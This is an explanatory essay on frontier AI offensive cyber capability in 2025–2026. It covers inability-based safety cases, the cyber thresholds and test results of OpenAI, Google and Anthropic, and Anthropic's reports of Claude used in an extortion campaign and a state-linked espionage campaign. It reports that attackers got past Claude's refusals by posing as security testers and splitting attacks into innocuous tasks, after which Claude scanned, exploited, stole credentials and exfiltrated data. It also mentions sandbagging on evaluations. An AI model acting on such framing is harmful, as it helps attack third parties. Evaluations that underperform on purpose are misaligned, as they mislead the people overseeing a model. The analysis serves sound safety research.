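# Frontier AI and offensive cyber capability, 2025–2026: from claims of inability to observed misuse

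## What does it mean to call a model safe because it lacks a capability?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. At present they are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their coding skill is useful to programmers but can also help someone break into computers, so developers test what a model could do for an attacker before they release it. They publish the tests and their conclusions with the model, in a document called a system card. For some years, they usually concluded that the model could not do enough harm to matter. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, cast doubt on that conclusion in November 2025, when it reported an espionage campaign run mostly by its own model.

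The reassurance is an inability claim: a model is safe to release because it could not do the harmful thing even with no safeguards. The term comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation introduced them in 1965, and aviation, rail and other industries followed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments open to an AI developer by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant, who could not steal it if the door stood open. That is inability. The robber may be in jail, which Clymer and colleagues call control. Or the robber may simply not steal, which they call trustworthiness. (They add deference, where people accept the word of a credible AI adviser, for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.)

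A safeguards claim is that the model is capable of harm, but refusals, monitoring and access limits prevent it. A trustworthiness claim is that the model is capable of harm but reliably does not cause it, because of how the model itself behaves. The distinction is blurred in practice because developers train refusals into the model, so a refusal can count either as a safeguard or as the model's own conduct.

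The difference between a safeguards claim and an inability claim matters most when a user discovers a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) or a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Either event may immediately invalidate a safeguards claim. An inability claim, if true, still holds, because it never relied on the refusals or on the secrecy of the weights. Inability is the simplest of the safety arguments, but in one respect the most demanding, because the developer has to show that the model can't do something. As Clymer and colleagues point out, a developer can show that a model has a dangerous capability by letting it perform the task. A failed attempt proves much less, since a better prompt might have succeeded.

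### Some cyber vocabulary

An intrusion is a chain of steps, though in practice attackers skip some and repeat others. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out which machines the organisation exposes to the internet, what software they run and who works there. The attacker then gains initial access, perhaps through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a flaw in the software. Once inside, the attacker sets up a way to return, tries to gain an administrator's powers and moves to other machines on the same network (lateral movement). Finally, the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as copying data out or encrypting it for ransom.

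A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it or has fixed it. An n-day is a vulnerability already disclosed, often with a fix, that remains on systems whose owners have not updated them. Exploiting an n-day is usually easier, because the attacker can read the public description and compare the fixed version with the old one to find the flaw. N-day exploits can still do great damage, since many organisations update late. A model that cannot find zero-days may therefore still be quite useful to a criminal.

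Testers cannot have a model attack a real hospital, so they use substitutes. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver must break into a prepared system and find a hidden string, the "flag". Scoring is automatic because the solver either has the string or does not. A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can safely run multi-step attacks, including lateral movement. In both, the model usually works inside an agent framework, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop so that it can run a command, read the output and decide on the next command without human input between steps. The same model can score very differently in different frameworks.

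### The template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest public account of how an inability claim about cyber should work. The paper was a collaboration between the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to the institute's plain-language companion, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already implicitly making an inability argument. The template writes that argument out, without introducing a new test, so that readers can see where it might fail.

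The template's top-level objective is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues kept this qualitative because they thought nobody could yet rigorously link test scores to a numerical level of risk. They divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques already seen, and novel ones, which would use AI in ways nobody has yet observed. Only the conventional branch is fully an inability argument. Testers cannot check a model for an attack that no one has thought of, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm may come faster than the response, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons not to switch off its product.

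On the conventional branch, the developer first turns the objective into risk models. Each combines a threat actor (a person or group that carries out or attempts cyberattacks), a way of doing harm and a target. In the template's main example, the model helps a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, to discover and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The technical non-expert has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier is the "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience and the same budget. The tiers continue up to a well-resourced state that spends between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation.

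Uplift generally means how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with other available means. Goemans and colleagues use a stricter test, in which the model uplifts the analyst if the analyst performs at an apprentice's level or better when using it.

This step depends on two further claims. The first is that the developer has listed the risk models that matter, which is hard to know when governments keep some attack methods secret. The second is that considering only the easiest risk models is enough, because a model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks very probably cannot help with harder ones. This second claim is reasonable if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, but less so if a model is poor at guiding beginners and good at saving experts time.

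Next, the developer replaces each risk model with proxy tasks, which testers can run safely and which should predict the real ability. The proxy tasks for the analyst attacking infrastructure are two suites of CTF challenges, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. This step depends on the side-claim that the tasks resemble real attacks closely enough and that the pass mark is set correctly. To set the mark, the developer has to know how analysts and apprentices score without the model, using only internet search. Experiments can supply that baseline, though study volunteers lack a criminal's motives. Goemans and colleagues also warn that testers under pressure to release the model may choose tasks it does badly on.

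The last step is the evaluation. Testers can let the model work alone or with occasional human help, or they can run an uplift study, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's assistance. Goemans and colleagues want separate tests for agents because an attacker with some technical skill can build one and may achieve more with it than by typing questions into a chat window.

The safety argument then depends on the claim that the testers drew out the model's full ability, or at least as much of it as the attacker in question could. They may have made too little effort, using poor prompts, a weak agent framework or no fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging very unlikely in existing models and worried more about lack of effort. Attackers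 do not publish their improvements, and a state may be able to train a model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that is better than anything the testers have.

### A true result and a false conclusion

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 40 vulnerability challenges. Technical non-experts with internet search solve 9 on average, and apprentices solve 22. The model, working in the testers' agent framework with one attempt per challenge, solves 14. A second team checks the logs and finds no mistake. So the lowest claim in the template, that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline, is true. The developer infers from this that the model cannot raise an analyst to an apprentice's level, and therefore that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

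Now suppose that among the 26 challenges the model failed, there are 12 on which it succeeds one time in ten. If an attacker makes twenty more attempts at each, the chance of at least one success on a given challenge is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On average, that adds between 10 and 11 solved challenges and brings the total to more than 24, above the apprentices' 22. The test result is still true, but it measured only what the model did in one attempt, not what it could do in twenty. An attacker can often make that many attempts, because a working exploit is usually easy to recognize and a failed attempt may use only a little computing time.

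The inference can also fail without extra attempts. The suite may consist of small programs with planted flaws, while the water company's weakness is an n-day on a forgotten server that the model could find by checking thousands of machines. Or the analyst and the model may do better together than either would alone, because the analyst notices when the model is repeating steps without making progress.

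A subtler failure comes from the definition of uplift. The template's test counts uplift only when a criminal rises a tier, so it would miss an experienced criminal who uses the model to attack thirty companies in the time that one used to take. Goemans and colleagues recognized this gap and asked for further work on attacks that become larger or more frequent, and on AI systems that act by themselves instead of assisting a person, an ability they still called speculative.

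As one remedy, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which means that the developer also tests easier versions of the dangerous task and shows that the model fails those too. In the invented example, the margin was 8 challenges, and repeated attempts used it up. The AI Security Institute likewise holds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tasks, the pass mark and the testers' effort then matter more.

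*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates how confident a developer must be in each part of a seven-part fragment of the same template, taken from the branch on novel attacks. If all seven parts must hold and are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the whole drops to 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The paper notes that several separate lines of evidence for the same claim would ease the requirement. It also estimates the probability that each of eight weaknesses listed in the template is real, and puts seven of them between 62% and 73%. Those figures deserve little weight, because the "experts" behind them were fifty instances of a small language model playing assigned roles.

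In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a more basic criticism, that the template attaches evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks without an argument for why the evidence is sufficient. They also object more generally to calling a system safe because its developer found no problem in pre-release testing. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that the test flight is one check among many. The criticism is fair, but it applies to most safety claims based on pre-release tests, including claims about safeguards.

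### The forecast of 2024

Even the people who developed inability arguments did not expect them to remain the main argument for safety in the long run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, since developers were already testing for dangerous capabilities and system cards arguably made the argument already. But if capabilities kept growing, models would eventually cross developers' capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability at which a developer requires stronger protections. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. Past that point, a developer would have to argue that the model's capabilities would not lead to unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues saw no well-established way to support such an argument, and the stakes would also be higher by then.

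The forecast had no date and was conditional on continued progress, so it was fairly safe. Some months earlier, Clymer and colleagues had expected the same order, with inability first, then control, then trustworthiness. The British AI Security Institute's own work moved the same way. Its *Safety Cases* page lists the cyber inability template in December 2024 and an example safety case for safeguards against misuse in June 2025.

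### Four events that are easy to confuse

When an inability claim gives way, it can do so in several ways, and public discussion often runs them together.

A developer may announce that it can no longer rule out a capability. This means the evidence is no longer strong enough to show that the model lacks it, either because the safety margin has become too thin or because the model has passed the tests that used to separate safe models from unsafe ones. The developer then adds protections as a precaution, though the model may still lack the capability.

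A developer may declare that a model has the capability, usually on the basis of tests. The developer can then no longer claim that this model is safe because it lacks the capability. The declaration does not show that anyone has used the capability to do harm, or that earlier claims of inability were wrong, since older, weaker models may have lacked it.

Observed misuse of a model can be compatible with every inability claim in its system card. For example, criminals can use a model to translate ransom notes or tidy up their code, and no developer has claimed that its model could not translate.

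Observed misuse refutes a claim of inability only when it shows an ability that the developer had denied. To establish this, someone has to find the earlier denial, check that it covered the same model, task and level of skill, and show that the ability came from the model rather than from the attacker's expertise or ready-made tools. Incident reports often leave the source of the ability unclear. If the developer had already conceded the capability and released the model on the claim that safeguards made it safe, a successful attack is evidence against the safeguards and doesn't bear on the question of inability.

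## What did developers say about cyber capability before November 2025?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made the clearest claim of inability on cyber in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide what protections a model needs. In the version dated 15 April, OpenAI said its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Its tests had shown that its best models, even with every safeguard removed, were not "capable enough to pose severe risks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

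This claim covered only severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A ransomware attack that costs a hospital $20 million is far below that threshold, and OpenAI had not denied that its models could help with one. The company also expected the claim to stop being true soon, as its systems became able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the policy, that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards.

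### High and Critical

OpenAI set two capability thresholds for cyber, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the search for "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities and the writing and use of exploits for them. (A hardened target is one its owner has taken care to secure.) A model is Critical if, with the right tools and no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given "only a high level desired goal".

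The High threshold mostly concerns the volume of attacks. OpenAI feared that a High model would automate known kinds of attack and so upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Only the definition of Critical includes new kinds of attack. At that level, OpenAI was concerned about a single actor breaking into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

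The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold vague and objected to the word "automating", because a model might greatly boost human attackers well before it automated their work. OpenAI introduced its two examples with "including", so a model that removed a bottleneck by assisting people could arguably count as High too. But the definition contains no test score and does not specify what "reasonably hardened" means, so careful readers could disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold. The same commentary described cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a developer runs on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered before large-scale misuse and the developer could then withdraw the model.

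### The tests of o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI first applied these definitions to o3 and the smaller o4-mini, released in April 2025. In the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI concluded that neither model reached High. An earlier version of the framework had four grades, and under it OpenAI had rated a predecessor, o3-mini, Low on cyber. The new version defined only High and Critical, so the ratings no longer showed whether a model had risen from Low to Medium.

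OpenAI based this assessment on two kinds of test. In one, it gave o3 and o4-mini more than 100 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and a machine loaded with standard hacking tools. It counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. o3 solved 89% of the high-school-level challenges, 68% of the university-level ones and 59% of the professional-level ones, while o4-mini solved 80%, 55% and 41%.

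The other test was a cyber range with two scenarios. In the harder one, OpenAI imitated the network of a small online retailer. The model started with access to one machine. It had to find a server that required no login, take an administrator's password from it and log in to the shop's website. There it had to exploit a publicly known flaw, plant a program that accepts remote commands and use it to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each of three conditions, giving the model only the goal, the goal and a rough plan, or part of the solution code. No model succeeded with only the goal or with the plan, but o3 and o4-mini often succeeded when given part of the code.

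The easier scenario had only two machines and a password in an unprotected file, and the results were the same. Given only the goal, o4-mini reached the last flaw but could not exploit it properly. OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions of the models on the range, trained to answer even unsafe requests. This matters for a claim of inability because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of skill.

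OpenAI also hired Pattern Labs, a security company, to test o3 on challenges that Pattern Labs had developed. The model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It sometimes treated a small setback as a serious failure and abandoned a working strategy. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

The range results are better evidence for OpenAI's conclusion than the CTF scores. A model that cannot complete a two-machine exercise even with a rough plan is unlikely to automate attacks on well-defended companies. OpenAI wrote that the models had not sufficiently succeeded at the professional CTF challenges, but o3 had solved more than half of them, and the definition of High gives no pass mark. The range also mainly tested whether a model could do everything alone. When OpenAI supplied the missing piece of code,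 the models carried out the rest of the attack, and a skilled human attacker could have supplied that code too. OpenAI had Pattern Labs' judgement on whether the models would help such an attacker, but the system card reports no trial in which people attacked systems with and without the model.

In August 2025, OpenAI likewise wrote in the GPT-5 system card that the GPT-5 series "does not meet the threshold for high cyber risk" (quoted in de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). GPT-5 performed about as well as o3 on CTF challenges and could not solve any of the range scenarios unaided. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, also tested GPT-5 and found it better at planning and carrying out multi-step attacks. But GPT-5 sometimes identified the right approach and then did not take it, and Irregular judged that it was not a dependable offensive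 tool.

De Moor and Ziegler work for XBOW, which sells an automated service that breaks into customers' systems so that the customers can fix the flaws. They replaced the combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models in XBOW's agent framework with GPT-5, and the pass rate on their internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. The new agent also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

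XBOW changed the model and kept the framework, so its experiment does not show that the framework doubled what GPT-5 could do, as the title of their article suggests. OpenAI found GPT-5 no better than o3, but at XBOW, where o3 had been disappointing, GPT-5 was the best model yet. OpenAI's tests may therefore have missed an improvement that an attacker with good software could use. XBOW has an interest in this finding, and its figures have not been independently checked. Still, de Moor and Ziegler did not dispute OpenAI's results, and OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds, since better agent frameworks could raise them substantially.

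Scores from different OpenAI documents are also inconsistent. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a December post that warned of future High models, gives GPT-5's CTF score as 27%. That is less than half of o3's 59%, but OpenAI had found the two models comparable on the same test, so it must have changed either the challenges or the scoring between documents.

### Google's alert

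Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. For some weeks, the public had no conclusion from Google about its best model's cyber capability. When Google published its conclusion, it included a warning about cyber capability that OpenAI's system card for o3 had not given.

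Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the developer does nothing to reduce it. Two of these levels concern cyber capability. A model reaches the autonomy level if an attacker can use it to "drastically reduce the cost" of complete attacks on organisations "with a limited security posture", for example by fully automating them. It reaches the uplift level if it can "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and so cut attackers' overall costs to a tenth or less.

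Google set an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model passes the threshold, a later one might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The threshold is a formal version of the safety margin that Clymer and colleagues recommended for inability arguments. When a model passes it, Google must work out how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, Google may not release it generally until an internal body has approved a safety case for it.

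Google's autonomy level concerns poorly defended organisations, while OpenAI's High threshold mentions reasonably hardened ones, so in this respect Google set the lower bar. Google's uplift level depends on how much attackers save, so a model could reach it by helping a skilled team, without automating any attacks.

Google tested for autonomy with three sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which it rated easy, medium and hard. Google recognized that these tests could rule out autonomy but not uplift. A model that fails to break into a server by itself might still speed up people's work on parts of an attack that the challenges do not cover. Google therefore tested for uplift with a new set of 48 challenges on four skills that real attacks require: reconnaissance, making hacking tools, using existing ones, and staying hidden.

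The easy and medium CTF sets had become too easy to distinguish between Gemini models, and the hard set was still too difficult, so the skills challenges were more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hardest, which Google had set at the level of an experienced professional. A challenge counted as solved if any of the model's 30 to 50 attempts succeeded. The model used a simple agent framework that prompted it to plan and let it run commands.

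Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither critical level, but the model had passed the alert threshold for uplift. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the uplift level, and it accelerated its work on protections and began testing more often. No model reached the level in those additional tests. Google DeepMind published these results before it replaced its framework with version 3.0 on 22 September 2025.

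Outside groups also tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They examined whether it gave attackers new skills and whether it sped up repetitive work so attackers could do more of it. Goemans and colleagues had identified the second kind of help as a gap in their own template. The groups found the model capable at cyber tasks and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google published no figure for how much faster it would make an attacker.

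Google explicitly denied that the model had either of two named abilities. It did not argue that the model was therefore safe to release, but left that question to its framework, which requires a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro had already used up the safety margin on uplift, the denial is best read as a statement about mid-2025 that Google did not expect to hold for long.

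### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and each higher level requires stronger protections. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated that the policy set no formal threshold for cyber at any level and that cyber instead required "ongoing assessment".

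Anthropic still used the policy's labels, applying ASL-3 to cyber capabilities that could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones run many more operations at once, and ASL-4 to those that could do the same for sophisticated state attackers. Its main fear at ASL-4 was that a state with few resources could operate like a top-tier advanced persistent threat, a skilled and usually state-backed group that stays inside its targets' networks for a long time. Anthropic expected this to come from models that matched or exceeded experts at finding new vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them.

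Even if Opus 4 had clearly met the ASL-3 description for cyber, Anthropic's policy would not have required any protections as a result. Anthropic did release Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but as a precaution against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's tests resembled the other developers'. Opus 4 had standard hacking tools and 30 attempts at each CTF challenge. It solved 31 of 58 challenges, but only 3 of the 14 that Anthropic classed as hard. By category, it solved 12 of 15 on web applications, 8 of 22 on cryptography, 5 of 9 on exploiting insecure programs, 4 of 8 on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and 2 of 4 on networks of several machines. One of the network successes was the first by any Claude model without assistance.

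Anthropic regarded the network challenges and three cyber ranges, each with 25 to 50 machines, as key indicators of catastrophic risk. On the ranges, Opus 4 used a specialised agent framework developed with Carnegie Mellon University. The system card gives no scores for the ranges and says only that Opus 4 generally did better on all three than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic concluded from these results that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", but did not say what score would have changed that conclusion. For one set of AI research tasks in the same system card, it had committed in advance to ruling out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work if the model scored below 0.6. Without such a threshold for cyber, readers have to trust Anthropic's judgement that 31 of 58 is not too many. The American and British government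 institutes for AI testing also examined Opus 4 for cyber risks before its release, but Anthropic's summary does not report what they found.

Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August. Anthropic treated it as a small improvement and ran only automated tests, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*. The model solved 18 of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public CTF collection, compared with 16 for Opus 4. Anthropic stated that the model remained below the ASL-4 thresholds in every domain it had evaluated, including cyber, but repeated a few pages later that no cyber threshold existed at any level. The two statements are consistent only if the cyber "threshold" in the first means the informal description from May.

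Anthropic thus ruled out that Opus 4.1 could lift a poor state to the level of the best hackers in the world. It did not specifically rule out that a skilled group could use the model to attack many more targets at once, which belongs to the ASL-3 description. The broader statement about Opus 4 partly covers this possibility, because Anthropic counted the multiplication of economically catastrophic attacks as an ASL-3 danger. But an operation against thirty organisations could succeed without causing an economic catastrophe. Anthropic's claim of inability was implicit, the capability it denied was loosely defined, and its policy did not make the release depend on that denial.

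### What attackers were doing

Some developers also investigated how attackers used their models. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research, translation and help with code. The groups became more productive, but the companies did not find that they had gained new abilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group reached much the same conclusion about Gemini in January 2025. As late as August 2025, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said she had not seen anybody find something novel with AI.

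These reports agreed with the system cards, which made the inability claims more believable. But they are a different kind of evidence, because a developer that searches its own customers' accounts learns only what the attackers it caught were doing, not what undetected attackers were doing or what a more ambitious attacker could have done with the same model. Both reports also describe models older than o3. An attacker in 2024 had much less reason to build an agent framework, since the models of the time soon went wrong on long tasks.

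A lack of novelty also doesn't settle whether a model was below the developers' thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold is about scale, and both of Google's critical levels are about cost. A criminal who uses a model to run n-day exploits against hundreds of companies finds nothing new but could still be doing what those thresholds describe. Adkins's remark is closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's description of ASL-4, both of which concern new vulnerabilities or new methods.

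In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic argued that models had reached an inflection point and become useful for cyber work in practice. Its message was mainly for defenders, whom it urged to start using AI before attackers gained an advantage. When developing Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, it had worked to improve the model's ability to find and repair flaws in code, and had avoided training that clearly favoured attack, such as writing malware.

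The argument was consistent with the conclusion about Opus 4, because a model can be useful to security professionals without being catastrophically risky. But a defender who wants to repair a vulnerability starts with the same search as an attacker who wants to exploit it, so any model useful for that search was useful to both.

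## What happened in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025?

Anthropic had already caught a criminal using Claude to break into organisations by the time it urged defenders to take up AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes the case under the label GTG-2002. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which can write code and run commands on a computer. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

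The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for weak ones, helped to collect passwords during live break-ins, disguised malicious programs so that antivirus software would miss them, and sorted the stolen files. It also analysed victims' financial records to suggest ransom amounts and wrote a tailored ransom note for each victim. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic called this way of working "vibe hacking", a term security researchers already used.

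In November, Anthropic contrasted the espionage campaign with GTG-2002, in which it said humans had remained "very much in the loop". Its August account of GTG-2002 had put more weight on Claude's independence, crediting Claude Code with both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Both descriptions can be true if Claude took part in every stage while the criminal directed each one. That seems the likelier reading, since the criminal had given Claude standing instructions on methods and priorities, and Anthropic described some of Claude's work as real-time assistance. The decisions that humans kept are a better guide to what changed between the two operations than Anthropic's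 labels, since it called the integration of AI "unprecedented" in both.

### The operation and its targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the operation it labelled GTG-1002. The company spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. On 13 November it published a full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter post under the same title.

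A month later Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, described the case under oath to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. He said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. His testimony is printed in the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

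The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that there were as many as four, and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic did not name the victims. It told the newspaper that the hackers had not breached the US government, but would not say whether they had tried.

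Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. He said the operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not disclose.

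A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had offered no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Some security researchers also found the attribution odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model instead of an American service whose owner would probably notice. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, to send Washington a message. But Graham testified that the group had invested significant resources in evading detection, which fits poorly with her suggestion. A simpler explanation is that the group wanted a capable coding agent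 and accepted the risk of losing its accounts. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can properly weigh the attribution, because the infrastructure evidence is private and the office hours would fit many organisations in the same time zone.

### Who did what

The attackers built an agent framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into tasks, distributed them among several instances of Claude and tracked the results. Claude used network scanners, password crackers and other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators posed as security professionals testing a client's defences and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

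Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, the choice of targets, humans made the decisions and Claude did very little.

The second phase was reconnaissance. Claude catalogued the targets' systems, examined how users logged in to them and looked for possible weaknesses. It worked on several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's internal network and identified the most valuable systems, such as databases. Anthropic described this phase as nearly autonomous, but according to Klein, Claude sent its findings to an operator and did not test the target's defences until the operator had reviewed them.

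In the third phase, Claude looked for vulnerabilities and tested whether it could exploit them. In an example Anthropic gives, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let outsiders make the server send requests for them. It researched how to exploit the flaw, wrote the exploit, checked that it worked and produced a report. After an operator read the report and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and began to explore the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes. Flaws of this type are well known, but Anthropic did not say whether this particular flaw was already known, so the example does not show that Claude found a zero-day.

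In the fourth phase, Claude extracted passwords and other credentials from the systems it had reached, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. The operators had to authorise Claude to use stolen credentials for lateral movement. They also reviewed what it had collected and decided whether it could enter particularly sensitive systems.

Anthropic reported that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data theft. In the report's second timed example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, mapped its structure, extracted account details and identified the accounts with the highest privileges. It created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary. Claude's work took two to six hours. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reading the summary and approving what to take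 out of the network.

The last phase was documentation. Throughout the campaign, Claude kept structured notes on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. An operator could use these notes to resume an interrupted attack or take over from a colleague. Anthropic called this phase fully autonomous. It also found evidence that humans later gave other teams access to some victims' systems for longer operations, which the report does not describe.

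Anthropic's shorter post refers to "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob T. Lee, head of research at the security training organization SANS Institute, took this to mean that humans intervened only four to six times in the whole operation. But the full report often uses "campaign" for the work against a single target. It describes operators starting "campaigns" by entering a target, and Claude keeping a separate context for each "active campaign". On that reading, 30 targets could have required up to 180 decisions, though the real number would be lower because most of the attacks failed, many of them probably before the later decisions.

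These decisions were often brief. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the operator would tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure about a result that looked wrong. Even a short review can matter a great deal, because the operator may be the only one who notices that Claude has not actually gained access.

### The 80–90% figure

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the "tactical work" independently, and that humans contributed 10–20% of the total effort. The 80–90% figure, which news coverage often repeated, is less precise than it looks.

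Anthropic could see the operators' requests and Claude's responses but not what the operators did on their own machines, so it inferred the division of labour between the operators and Claude from the pace, number and pattern of the requests. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a person can type instructions and read replies. Claude also received much more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic took as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader. Anthropic did not explain how it calculated a percentage from this evidence.

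The signs are good evidence of automation, but they do not show how much Claude decided, since an ordinary script can also send several requests per second. The framework kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined results from different sessions. Claude was carrying out a plan written by humans if the framework's code fixed the order of the steps, but doing something closer to a hacker's job if Claude chose the steps based on what it found. Anthropic described both kinds of behaviour but did not say how much of the work fell into each.

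The statements also differ on what the percentage measures. In the full report it is a share of tactical work, while in the post it is a share of "the campaign". In his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham called it an estimate of how much of the work "that previously required humans" the group had automated. A human team would not have scanned every service or read every stolen file, so Claude may have done some work that no human would have done.

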